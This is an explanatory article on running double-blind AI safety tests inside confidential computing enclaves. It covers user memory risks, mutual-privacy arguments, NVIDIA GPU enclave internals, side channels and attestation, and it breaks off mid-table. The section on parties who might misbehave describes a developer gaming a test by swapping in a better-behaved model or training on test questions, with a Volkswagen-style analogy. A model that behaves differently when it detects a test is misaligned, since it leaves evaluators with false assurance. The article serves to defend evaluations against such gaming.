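# Confidential computing enclaves for testing private AI models together with private user data

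## What would be tested, whose secrets are at stake, and what an enclave is

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. Encryption already protects data in storage and data crossing a network, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt data before computing with it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. Some newer processors can set aside an isolated, encrypted area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Since 2024, a few AI developers and outside evaluators have tried using enclaves to test AI models. In these tests, called double-blind evaluations, the developer loads its secret model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves), the evaluator loads secret test questions, and neither sees the other's data.

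Many assistants now also remember their users, which makes the user a third party with something to protect. Suppose an auditor, an outside body that designs the test and needs to trust the result, asks whether memory makes an assistant less safe. One user agrees to take part, and the auditor writes 200 test conversations, each of which tempts the assistant into a particular failure, such as giving dangerous medical advice or disclosing another person's private details. The assistant goes through all 200 twice, once with the user's memory and once without it. If it fails *b* conversations only with memory and *c* conversations only without it, memory has changed its failure rate by (*b* − *c*)/200. With *b* = 18 and *c* = 4, the assistant fails seven percentage points more often when it remembers the user. Models answer with some randomness, so one mismatched pair proves little and the auditor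 has to look at the total. The test conversations must also not change the memory, or earlier ones would influence later ones.

The test involves three secrets with three different owners.

| Secret | Owner | Who would gain from learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, and the inference code that runs them | The developer | Competitors, hostile governments, anyone who wants the model without its safeguards |
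| User state: the memory and everything else that personalises the assistant | The user, though the developer normally holds it | Advertisers, insurers, employers, blackmailers, a curious auditor |
| Test questions | The auditor | The developer, which could train on them; for subjects like biological weapons, anyone who wants the dangerous details they contain |

### What the assistant remembers, and why the test needs it

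User state is everything that makes one person's assistant differ from the base model: saved memories, chat history, files, the indexes that software uses to search them, and any weights fine-tuned for that person. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. A connected mailbox contains emails from other people, so one user's consent does not cover everyone whose words are in the test.

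The state also keeps changing. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads across many conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore later becomes a past one. Users can review a summary, but OpenAI says it may leave out details and sources that the assistant can still use. An auditor who needed a faithful copy would therefore have to get it from the developer's system, because the user could not make one from the summary.

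Two studies of donated ChatGPT histories suggest what such a copy would expose. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users. They found personal data, as European data protection law defines it, in 28% of the entries and psychological information in 52%. ChatGPT had stored something about the health of 35% of the participants. One entry records the user's name and fear of failure over career decisions. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found personal health data in 21% of them.

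In both samples, ChatGPT created at least 95% of the memory entries without an explicit request. Both teams identified requests by matching words such as "remember", so they will have missed some unusual phrasings, and both used language models to label sensitive content. Errors from these methods could change the percentages somewhat, but they would hardly change the general finding that most users did not choose what is in their memory and may not know what they would be handing over.

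Testing the base model alone would leave the question unanswered, because memory changes behaviour and this would cover only the 200 runs without memory. The closest existing experiment to the 400 runs is in *Remembering More, Risking More*, by Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026). They gave AI office assistants a growing history of harmless tasks, froze the memory at intervals, and ran the same 40 probes on each frozen copy and on a version with no memory. They attributed a failure to memory only if the assistant failed with it, passed without it, and had drawn the unsafe content from something it retrieved. On two synthetic workloads, a medical practice and a university registrar, memory designs that search widely through old material reached failure rates of roughly 30% to 50% as the history grew, while a design that favours recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The upward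 trend is more reliable than the rates themselves. The team picked some probes because they had caused failures in a pilot run, and it warns against reading such rates as failure rates in everyday use.

The same study shows why the runs without memory are necessary. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave an assistant the real emails of one employee at Enron, the energy company, and violations increased as the company approached collapse. They also increased for the assistant without memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive.

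Memory has similar effects in commercial products. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok to remember that the user preferred an insecure programming habit, then had them write code in new sessions. The share of vulnerable code rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the product and the programming language. ChatGPT mentioned the memory in only 2.3% of cases and Gemini in 10.3%, so a user would rarely have noticed the cause. Memories can also mislead in subtler ways. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents with memory, includes a case where a stored remark that coffee once relieved a migraine may lead an assistant to recommend coffee and give too little weight to medical caution.

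However, Chen and colleagues planted the memories they tested, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues built theirs from synthetic records and old email. Neither experiment measured how a living person's accumulated memory affects that person's assistant, which is what the auditor in the example wants to know.

### What the ordinary arrangements expose

The cheapest way to run the 400 conversations would be inside the product. ChatGPT's temporary chats come close to the right design, since the user can choose beforehand whether a chat draws on existing memories, and the chat adds nothing to them. A small flaw is that even with personalisation off, OpenAI may still use limited safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations, which a safety test may well stage. The larger problem is that OpenAI's servers would receive every question.

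Professional evaluators have the same difficulty. They usually work through an API, the interface by which outside software sends requests to a model on the developer's machines, and the developer receives their questions in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*. Some developers offer to retain nothing, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outsiders cannot easily verify such a promise. They add that benchmark makers withhold some questions for this reason, as when the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

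The auditor could instead ask for the weights and run everything on its own machines. That would protect the questions completely, but the developer would have to rely on the auditor to keep the weights secure. A few evaluators with close ties to a developer get weights for other kinds of test. But Trask and colleagues know of no case of a developer giving an outsider the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) just to keep a benchmark secret.

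Copying the user's memory to the auditor exposes the user, and removing names offers only weak protection. Software had already replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders in the archives that Zaman and Hoque studied, but their analysis still rated 3.6% of the conversations a high or extreme privacy risk. Redaction also damages the experiment, because the auditor is no longer testing the assistant that the user has.

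Contracts and supervised access can reduce all these exposures. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) observe that outside research on such systems has typically required lengthy legal agreements, a secure physical facility or tight limits on what researchers may ask, and that these arrangements are hard to repeat at scale.

### The case for mutual privacy, and the person it leaves out

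Bucknall and colleagues generalize from these difficulties, arguing that an external evaluation cannot be fully reliable unless it protects both the developer and the evaluator. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the set of things the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> the set of things the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> what the owner needs from the evaluator. If these overlap as well, the problem is mutual. The model's weights are an obvious example of the first overlap. The second is less obvious, since a developer doesn't strictly need to read the test questions. But it does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and it usually gets that by monitoring the questions.

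Their main illustration of why evaluators need secrecy is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in certain cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and changed how the emission controls worked accordingly. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test. An AI developer would find it easier to game a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

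One objection to secret tests is that they are hard for anyone else to criticise, so a bad evaluator could use the secrecy to conceal poor work. Another is that developers know their models best, and secrecy limits how much they can help. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer the first objection by proposing to accredit evaluators, and the second by arguing that deeper access to the model would bring many of the same benefits while keeping the evaluator independent. The second answer is less convincing, since deeper access is what developers are most reluctant to grant. For the 400 runs, a compromise seems possible in which the developer and auditor work out the procedure together on practice questions and the auditor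 keeps the real questions secret.

The argument has only two actors, though, while the running example has three. The third is a user with a private set *P*<sub>U</sub>, and the auditor needs to learn the effect of something in that set. The user needs assurance that the auditor's questions will not extract the memory, and so needs to know something about questions that the auditor wants to hide. The developer already holds the memory and, for personal ChatGPT accounts, may train on it if the user leaves the relevant setting on. A test cannot restore privacy that the user has already given up, but it can reasonably aim to give no one else access to the memory.

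### What an enclave offers

An enclave is meant to replace trust in people with trust in a machine. It is designed to guard against the host, meaning whoever owns or runs the computer, controls its system software and often has physical access to it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, lists the operating system, system administrators, the service provider and the infrastructure owner among the parties an enclave should keep out.

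Trask and colleagues reduce the protection to two promises, which they call privacy and veracity. Privacy means that nobody outside the enclave can read the data in it, and veracity means that the program that ran is the one everyone agreed on. In the example, privacy would keep the host from reading the weights, the memory and the questions, and veracity would stop it from running some other program and returning invented scores.

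The second promise depends on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software an enclave is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes how one computer produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises it, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust the computer. The auditor would want that result before sending any questions, and the user would want it before releasing any memory.

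The first promise has a well-known weakness in side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that reveal secrets without any decryption. In a simple example from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a program multiplies by a secret number one binary digit at a time. It doubles for each 0, and doubles and adds for each 1. The additions take extra power and time, so someone who measures the processor's power use can read off the whole number, and someone with only a clock can estimate the proportion of 1s. The programmer can prevent this leak with a dummy addition for every 0, but other leaks come from the processor's design and are harder to remove.

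Neither promise protects the people who share an enclave from one another. If the developer's code inside the enclave copies the questions to an outside address, the hardware will still run it. Trask and colleagues therefore also require that everyone who contributes data know what the software will do with it and agree beforehand. This requirement is hard to meet when some of the software is a trade secret.

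### Who might misbehave

Five parties could spoil the test or profit from it, and they do not all need to break the enclave to do so.

- The developer could keep the questions for training, or load a better-behaved model for the occasion, or a trimmed version of the memory. Attestation can show which software ran in the enclave. It does not by itself show that the same weights and memory serve the user on an ordinary day.
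- The auditor could write questions that coax the assistant into reciting what it knows about the user. Even innocent questions can have this effect. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations a user asks about flash equipment for underwater photography, and the answer with memory names the user's exact camera, housing and lights. Anyone who reads the transcript learns what the user owns.
- The host could tamper with the system software, watch for side channels or attach equipment to the machine. It could also simply switch the machine off, which enclaves do nothing to prevent.
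- The chip maker vouches for the keys that sign attestations. If it mishandled them or lent them to someone, a fake enclave could pass for a real one.
- The user could plant memories to make the assistant look worse or better than it is. If the test conversations ended up in the chat history, the user could also pass the auditor's questions on.

Combinations of parties matter more than any single party. Trask and colleagues argue that the host and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, and that people who think this unlikely can rely on the enclave. The Confidential Computing Consortium is more cautious. It aims to make attacks by the host uneconomic, accepts that there is no absolute security, and excludes long, invasive physical attacks on the chip and tampering during its manufacture. Those exclusions matter more when the host is also the developer, as in the 2026 trial,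 where Google's cloud hosted a Google model. The party with the most to gain from reading the questions then has the machine in its own building, and the auditor and the user are relying on the chip maker and on how well the hardware withstands attacks by its owner.

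## How a processor and a GPU are joined into one protected machine

Large language models do most of their computing on GPUs, chips that perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A GPU needs an ordinary processor to receive requests, load the model and give it work, so an enclave for the 400 test conversations has to cover both chips and the connection between them. NVIDIA, whose GPUs dominate this field, has published only an outline of its design, so much of the detailed public knowledge comes from outsiders who watched the system run.

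### The processor's half

Cloud companies usually use a program called a hypervisor to divide a server into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor controls these machines and can ordinarily read all their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP remove that ability, turning a virtual machine into an enclave called a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's GPU protection works only together with a confidential virtual machine, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University.

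When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor creates a new encryption key for it. A circuit on the processor chip encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. The data is unencrypted only inside the processor chip, so anyone who reads the separate memory chips gets ciphertext. The hypervisor never holds the key, and the processor destroys the key when the virtual machine shuts down.

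Encryption alone would not stop the host from overwriting a page of memory or swapping two pages, so TDX and SEV-SNP also restrict what the host's software can do to private pages. AMD's older SEV offered weaker protection against such tampering. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's own design paper, recommends SEV-SNP for this reason.

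The host still decides when the virtual machine runs and which physical memory it occupies. It also carries all disk and network traffic, because the disk and network devices are outside the enclave and cannot read its private memory. Software inside the enclave must therefore encrypt anything it stores or sends before the host receives it. During the test, the host could not read a conversation in transit, but it could see when each one began and roughly how much data went in and out. Several known attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP start from the host's control over timing and memory layout.

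### Following the weights and a prompt

A GPU has its own memory, and the PCIe link that connects it to the processor is open to anyone who can attach a probe, so the two chips need shared keys. At start-up, NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a line that others can read. Gu and colleagues found that on an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret, including 32 for the "copy engines" that move large blocks of data. The virtual machine also checks the GPU's attestation before sending it any work.

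After that, a block of weights and a test prompt take almost the same route.

| Step | What happens | Where the data is in plain form |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The encrypted weights or prompt come in through the host's disk or network | Nowhere on the machine |
| Opening | Software in the confidential virtual machine decrypts them | Inside the processor chip |
| Repacking | The driver encrypts them with a key that the GPU shares and puts the result in memory open to the host | Inside the processor chip, but not in the shared memory |
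| Crossing | A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over the PCIe link | Not on the link |
| Unpacking | The copy engine checks the data and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory | In GPU memory |
| Computation | The GPU runs the model | In GPU memory and on the GPU chip |
| Return | The GPU encrypts its output, and the virtual machine collects and decrypts it through shared memory | On the GPU, then inside the processor chip |

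Data has to pass through shared memory because the processor treats the GPU as an outside device and blocks it from the virtual machine's private memory. NVIDIA calls the shared areas bounce buffers. The host can read and alter them, so the encryption has to detect tampering as well as hide the contents. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message, and the receiver recomputes the tag. If the host changes anything, the tags don't match and decryption fails. Each side also keeps a running count that is used in the encryption, so decryption also fails if the host resends an old message.

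Model weights normally move from the processor to the GPU once, when the model loads. In *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), Red Hat and the Tinfoil project outline a design in which the developer encrypts the weights before sharing them and releases the key only after checking the enclave, so the host stores a file it cannot decrypt.

The processor has to split each prompt into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model takes as input. In *OTRO*, a study of how to protect this step, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried moving it to the GPU, where it ran about 632 times slower. For the runs with memory, software would normally look up the relevant memories and add them to the prompt before it is split. The auditor's questions and the user's memories would therefore exist as readable text in the processor's half of the enclave. The host cannot read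 that text directly, but the pattern of memory addresses that the software uses to look up tokens can reveal it.

### A fence around GPU memory

A GPU must compute on unencrypted data, which it holds both on its main chip and in the large memory stacks beside it. On NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, these stacks are sealed in the same package as the chip, so Lee and colleagues count them as trusted. An attacker would have to open the package and probe its internal wiring, and NVIDIA excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its design is meant to resist.

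It is unclear whether newer GPUs encrypt this memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of speed and cost, describes H100 memory as unprotected and says its successor, the B100, encrypts memory. However, the August 2025 release notes from NVIDIA (2025) mention encrypted memory traffic only for the RTX PRO 6000, a card with external memory chips, and not for the B200, a close relative of the B100. It is safer to assume that the weights, the prompt and the model's intermediate results are unencrypted in GPU memory during a test.

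In confidential mode, access rules protect data in the GPU's memory. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the registers that control the chip. Once a computing unit on the GPU has accessed protected memory, the hardware stops it from using unprotected memory, so a faulty program cannot easily leak its data there. NVIDIA also turns off the performance counters, because they could reveal what a program is doing, and limits remote-management tools to basic information about the card's health.

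Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading all 4.2 million addresses in the window through which the host normally controls an H100. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 addresses (8%) returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did. These counts are more informative than the team's claim in its conference slides that the firewall hides 99.78% of control registers. That percentage includes every address that returned zero, and most addresses had returned only errors before the firewall was turned on. NVIDIA has not published what the 1,042 addresses do, and the team asked it to explain why they need to stay open.

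### Several GPUs, and newer ones

A single H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for about 80 billion parameters at one byte each, with no room left for anything else. Larger models must be split across several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over fast NVLink connections. Those results depend on the prompt, so the connections need protection too.

NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, from the Hopper generation, do not fully protect a virtual machine that uses several GPUs. Their original confidential mode covers one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them, but encrypts only the traffic between the processor and the GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left the GPU-to-GPU traffic unencrypted for speed. An auditor who agreed to this mode would have to trust that nobody taps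 the links inside the server, which is unwise if the developer owns the building.

Blackwell, the next generation, has hardware for encrypting NVLink, but software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited confidential virtual machines on Blackwell to one GPU each and called the limit temporary. The first general release of its reference design for confidential containers supports several B200s in one virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, and NVIDIA has since added the B300. All the GPUs must go to the same virtual machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran language models across eight B200s with the links encrypted. They measured speed and did not audit security, but their experiments at least show that the arrangement works in practice.

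Eight B200s together have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, which would fit a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with space for the conversations. Using more than one server is harder because NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential mode. Data for another server therefore has to pass through the processor.

Bounce buffers may eventually disappear. Under newer standards for protected device input and output, the virtual machine would check the GPU once and then give it access to the virtual machine's private memory, while hardware at each end encrypted the PCIe link. This would be faster, and it would remove a source of mistakes because software would no longer have to pick out and encrypt each kind of data separately. Intel and AMD have designs for the processor side, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe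 support in Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for parts of the scheme in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid still found bounce buffers in use that June.

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the enclave to a whole rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors. NVIDIA lists it as in full production. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, by Aubrey, a marketing director at NVIDIA, describes it as the first rack-scale enclave. Its table marks confidential computing as supported on Vera and unavailable on Grace, the company's previous processor, which suggests that racks pairing Grace with Blackwell GPUs lack the processor's half of an enclave. This description comes from the manufacturer, so it is much weaker evidence than the outside tests of the H100.

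Newer hardware also does not determine who is kept outside the enclave. NVIDIA's current documentation describes one arrangement, for AI labs that run dedicated machines, that shuts out the infrastructure's owner but still requires trust in the lab's own host software and administrators. This might be enough for a developer that only wants to keep its weights from a cloud company. The auditor and the user also need protection from the developer's staff, so they would need the other arrangement, in which a confidential virtual machine isolates the work from the host's privileged software.

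### What an outside team could reconstruct

Gu and colleagues investigated how the H100's protection works. NVIDIA's overview papers name the specialised processors inside the GPU but barely explain them, and its patents give more detail, but in broad legal language. The public sources are also inconsistent in places. For example, NVIDIA assigned attestation to one of these processors in a conference talk and to a different one in its patents.

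NVIDIA publishes the source code of the drivers that run in the operating system's kernel, so the team added logging to those drivers and recorded each exchange with the GPU. Because the CUDA libraries, through which programs use the GPU, are closed-source, the team replaced OpenSSL, the public encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy and logged which keys it used. They then compared the results with the patents. They did all of this on a server with AMD processors and SEV-SNP, using one H100 at a time.

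They identified six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, but queue positions and message headers readable and open to changes |
| Small memory transfers through the control processor | Contents encrypted, but the time taken gives a clue to the size |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted; the host can see when a new report arrives, which is a low risk |
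| Moving memory pages between the two chips | Mostly encrypted, but one set-up channel has exposed queues and completion signals |
| Erasing GPU memory | Commands signed but readable, with unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA, which carries weights, prompts and the programs that process them | Unknown |

None of these findings revealed a weight or a prompt. The most serious finding concerns the first route. The command queues are in shared memory, along with a table of their addresses whose first entry is the table's own address. A host can therefore find the table by searching for a page of memory that contains its own address. The host can then follow the commands as they pass, and may also be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder them by changing the queue positions. It cannot forge a command because it does not have the key.

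The erasure route wipes GPU memory before something else uses it. Its exposed signals matter more to the user than to the developer, because a false completion signal might lead the driver to treat a page as clean too early. Gu and colleagues point out that the host could manipulate the signals, but they did not demonstrate such an attack. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the exposed queue information and hiding the timing differences.

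The largest gap is CUDA, in the last row of the table. It carries what an audit needs to protect, and the team could not follow what happens inside it. They saw it collect the right sort of keys and call OpenSSL, but the rest of their account is what they call "reasoned speculation". Asad and Grunseid have since filled in a small part. They copied 8.25 GiB of data from a B200 to the processor and counted the calls to OpenSSL's decryption function. The function processed 8.44 GiB in 17,505 calls, as expected if all the copied data crossed the link encrypted. The count gives no information about the smaller items that travel with the data, such as the settings for each GPU program. In their slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

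### Relying on firmware that outsiders cannot read

Every step in the table depends on firmware, the built-in software of the GPU's internal processors. It negotiates the keys, sets up the firewall, signs the attestation and erases the memory. The GPU starts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. An auditor can also compare the measurements in the GPU's attestation with reference values from NVIDIA. A match shows that the firmware is the version NVIDIA released, but not that this version is free of mistakes or of anything NVIDIA would want to hide.

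If the developer publishes the source code for the software inside the confidential virtual machine, anyone can read it, build the program and check that its measurement matches the one in the attestation. But the auditor has no source code for the GPU's firmware, and so has to trust the manufacturer about what a correct measurement means.

NVIDIA is probably more likely to make an ordinary mistake than to betray an auditor deliberately, because it has little obvious use for one auditor's questions and a lot of business to lose. NVIDIA designed the system so that existing programs would run without changes. Gu and colleagues trace many of the leaks to this choice, because engineers had to add protection separately to each old route. A developer that hosts its own test could take its time searching for similar mistakes on hardware identical to the machine it would use for the audit.

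The study also gives a fair reason to open more of the code. The team could assess five of the six routes largely because NVIDIA had published its kernel drivers, and the one it could not assess runs through closed libraries. Even with open firmware, the auditor would still depend on Intel or AMD to protect the confidential virtual machine. The weights, the questions and the user's memory all pass through that virtual machine before they reach the GPU, and it has full authority to configure the GPU, so a host that broke into it would not need to attack the GPU.

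## How each party checks what is running: attestation

Encrypted memory protects a secret only if its owner has sent it to a real enclave running the agreed software. An ordinary server can easily imitate an enclave over a network, so the developer, the auditor and the user each need evidence that the host cannot forge. Attestation provides this evidence through a chain of signatures and hashes that starts inside the processor.

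### From a secret in the chip to a decryption key

The manufacturer burns a different secret number into each processor. The chip derives a private signing key from this number, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. AMD's chips derive the key from their firmware version numbers as well, so the same chip signs with a different key after a security update. AMD's certificate for each key records the versions.

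Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a large service that relies on this chain. The service runs language models on WhatsApp messages, for example to summarise them, in enclaves designed to keep Meta out. Before the launch, the security firm Trail of Bits examined the service and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one in which WhatsApp took the firmware version from the attestation report, where an attacker who controlled old, vulnerable firmware could have entered a false number. Meta now reads the version from AMD's certificate.

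The next link is the measurement, which the processor makes with a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its first layers of software before they run. In Meta's service, these are the firmware, the kernel with its settings, and a small start-up file system. The start-up file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before continuing. A program in the main file system then checks the applications and the models.

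Other designs keep a running value in a protected register (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). If the register holds *m* and the machine is about to start a layer *L*, the new value is typically H(*m* ‖ H(*L*)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every layer and the order in which they started.

The chip then signs a report, which in simplified form is

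Sign(*M* ‖ *n* ‖ H(*pk*)).

Here *M* is the measurement and *n* is a nonce, a random number the verifier has just chosen and sent. The nonce shows that the report is new. WhatsApp's reports originally had no nonce, so someone who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and connection keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. The enclave generated the public key *pk*. The matching private key should never leave the enclave, so only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt a message encrypted with *pk*.

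The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the value it expects. It does this before releasing anything, because otherwise the weights or the memory would sit for a time in a machine that nobody had verified. For the weights, it releases the decryption key, since the host can already hold the encrypted file. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a commercial version for clusters of servers, in which a service that itself runs in an enclave gives such keys only to programs that pass attestation.

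### Tying the report to the right connection

A client may connect to the wrong machine even when the attestation report contains a nonce and a public key. Most encrypted internet connections use a protocol called TLS, which begins with a handshake where the two sides agree on keys. Many systems send the report during this handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated protocol checker to analyse seven ways of linking such a report to the connection, and finds that all seven allow relay attacks.

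The attacker first needs the enclave's temporary private key, which they might be able to guess if the enclave generated it from poor random numbers. They can then forward the client's nonce to the real enclave, pass the fresh report back to the client, and continue the connection from another computer. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, and argue that it must include a value derived from the secret the two sides now share.

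They list Meta's service among those still vulnerable in September 2026. Meta's white paper, updated in October, still describes a nonce and a public key in a certificate sent during the handshake. Although the list comes from a working draft and not an agreed standard, one affected company, Privasys, had already moved its software to the later kind of attestation. The auditor's 200 questions would be sent over such a connection, so it would be sensible to require the later kind for the test.

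### The GPU's separate report

An NVIDIA GPU has its own fused secret and its own certificate chain, which Gu and colleagues reconstructed by recording the certificates and reports that an H100 produced. At start-up, the GPU derives a key for signing reports from its secret and measurements of its firmware. Five certificates connect this key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an online NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

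It then requests the report. *EnclaveX* (2026) notes that the report also contains a nonce. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier downloads signed reference files from NVIDIA for that driver and firmware version and compares the records with the permitted values. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

The processor's report and the GPU's report come from different chips with different keys, so they have to be linked. In Meta's design, the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU while starting up and shuts down if the check fails. The processor's measurement covers the code for this check, so a remote party that recognises the measurement can conclude that a working virtual machine has accepted its GPU, without seeing the GPU's report. Gloria Z describes a variant from the company Tinfoil, in which the start-up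 program adds the result of the GPU check to the report that the processor signs. In C8s, a central verifier receives the evidence from both chips together.

All three arrangements depend on the software in the confidential virtual machine doing the check or passing on the evidence. This is easy to get wrong. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system at first had no security checks on its GPUs. A host might therefore have been able to attach a GPU with its protection turned off while the processor's report remained valid.

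### Connecting a hash to source code

A measurement alone shows only that a machine is running the same software as another machine with the same measurement. Someone still has to match the measurement to readable source code for the whole trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the enclave's security guarantees to hold.

The most direct method is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file, bit for bit. Trask and colleagues point out that participants can then rely on anyone they trust to rebuild the software, and that one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. The method cannot check the processor's firmware, because its source code is closed. But Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company cannot use the firmware to target one victim, because every customer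 of the chip gets the same version.

Reproducing a build exactly is difficult because compilers insert the time and date, and file systems list files in different orders. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of its packages that could not be reproduced fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. Builds that include digital signatures are especially hard to reproduce because outsiders don't have the signing keys, so nobody outside Google can exactly rebuild the enclave system from the 2026 trial. Google also verified the reports in that trial.

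Hugenroth and colleagues propose a substitute called an attestable build. An enclave starts from a public image, downloads the source code and records the code's hash. It then compiles the code in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the enclave, so that a malicious build script cannot alter the recorded hash. The hardware signs a statement containing the enclave's measurement and the hashes of the source code and the finished program. A recipient can check this statement in moments without compiling anything.

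The prototype built the Linux kernel, the large compiler Clang, and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. Starting the enclave added about 42 seconds, and the builds took 14% longer in total, or 62% longer with a hardened sandbox.

For AI audits, the main advantage is that the source code can stay secret. A developer could show its inference code to one reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could then confirm that the program in the enclave was built from the version the reviewer read. The drawback is that the auditor now trusts one enclave because of what another enclave signed, and a serious flaw in that type of hardware could undermine both. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build in enclaves from several manufacturers. If the results all match, the recipient needs only one of the manufacturers to be honest, and doesn't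 need to know which one.

Public logs address a different risk, that a company publishes one version of its software and secretly gives a chosen person another. Meta submits the hash of each release to a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the WhatsApp app connects only to enclaves whose software is in the log. Meta could still log a harmful version, but doing so would leave a lasting record that researchers could investigate. Entries expire after weeks or months, depending on their type. The app also checks a list of withdrawn versions, which Meta reissues every three hours.

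Many such logs use a tree of hashes that lets outsiders prove that nobody has removed or changed an old entry. Meta's white paper acknowledges in a footnote that Cloudflare's log is a simpler list, so its users have to trust Cloudflare more. Trail of Bits also found that outsiders could not fully rebuild WhatsApp's virtual machine images, and says that Meta has made progress on this but has not solved it.

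Parties can also use a log to fix the approved configuration in advance. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a funding agency sign a list of approved hashes for its model, scoring rules, prompt template and software, and log it before assessing any applications. The agency could not then change the rules unnoticed. The parties to the 400 conversations could log a similar list before the test.

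### What the developer, the auditor and the user would check

Each party would send its own nonce, verify the chip's signature and certificates, and compare the measurement with the value on the agreed list, so none of them would have to rely on another's check.

| Party | What it would want to establish | What it would then release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The program can output nothing except the agreed results, and the GPU is in confidential mode | The key to the weights |
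| Auditor | The inference code has no way to send the questions out, and the hash of the weights is the one the developer committed to | The 200 questions |
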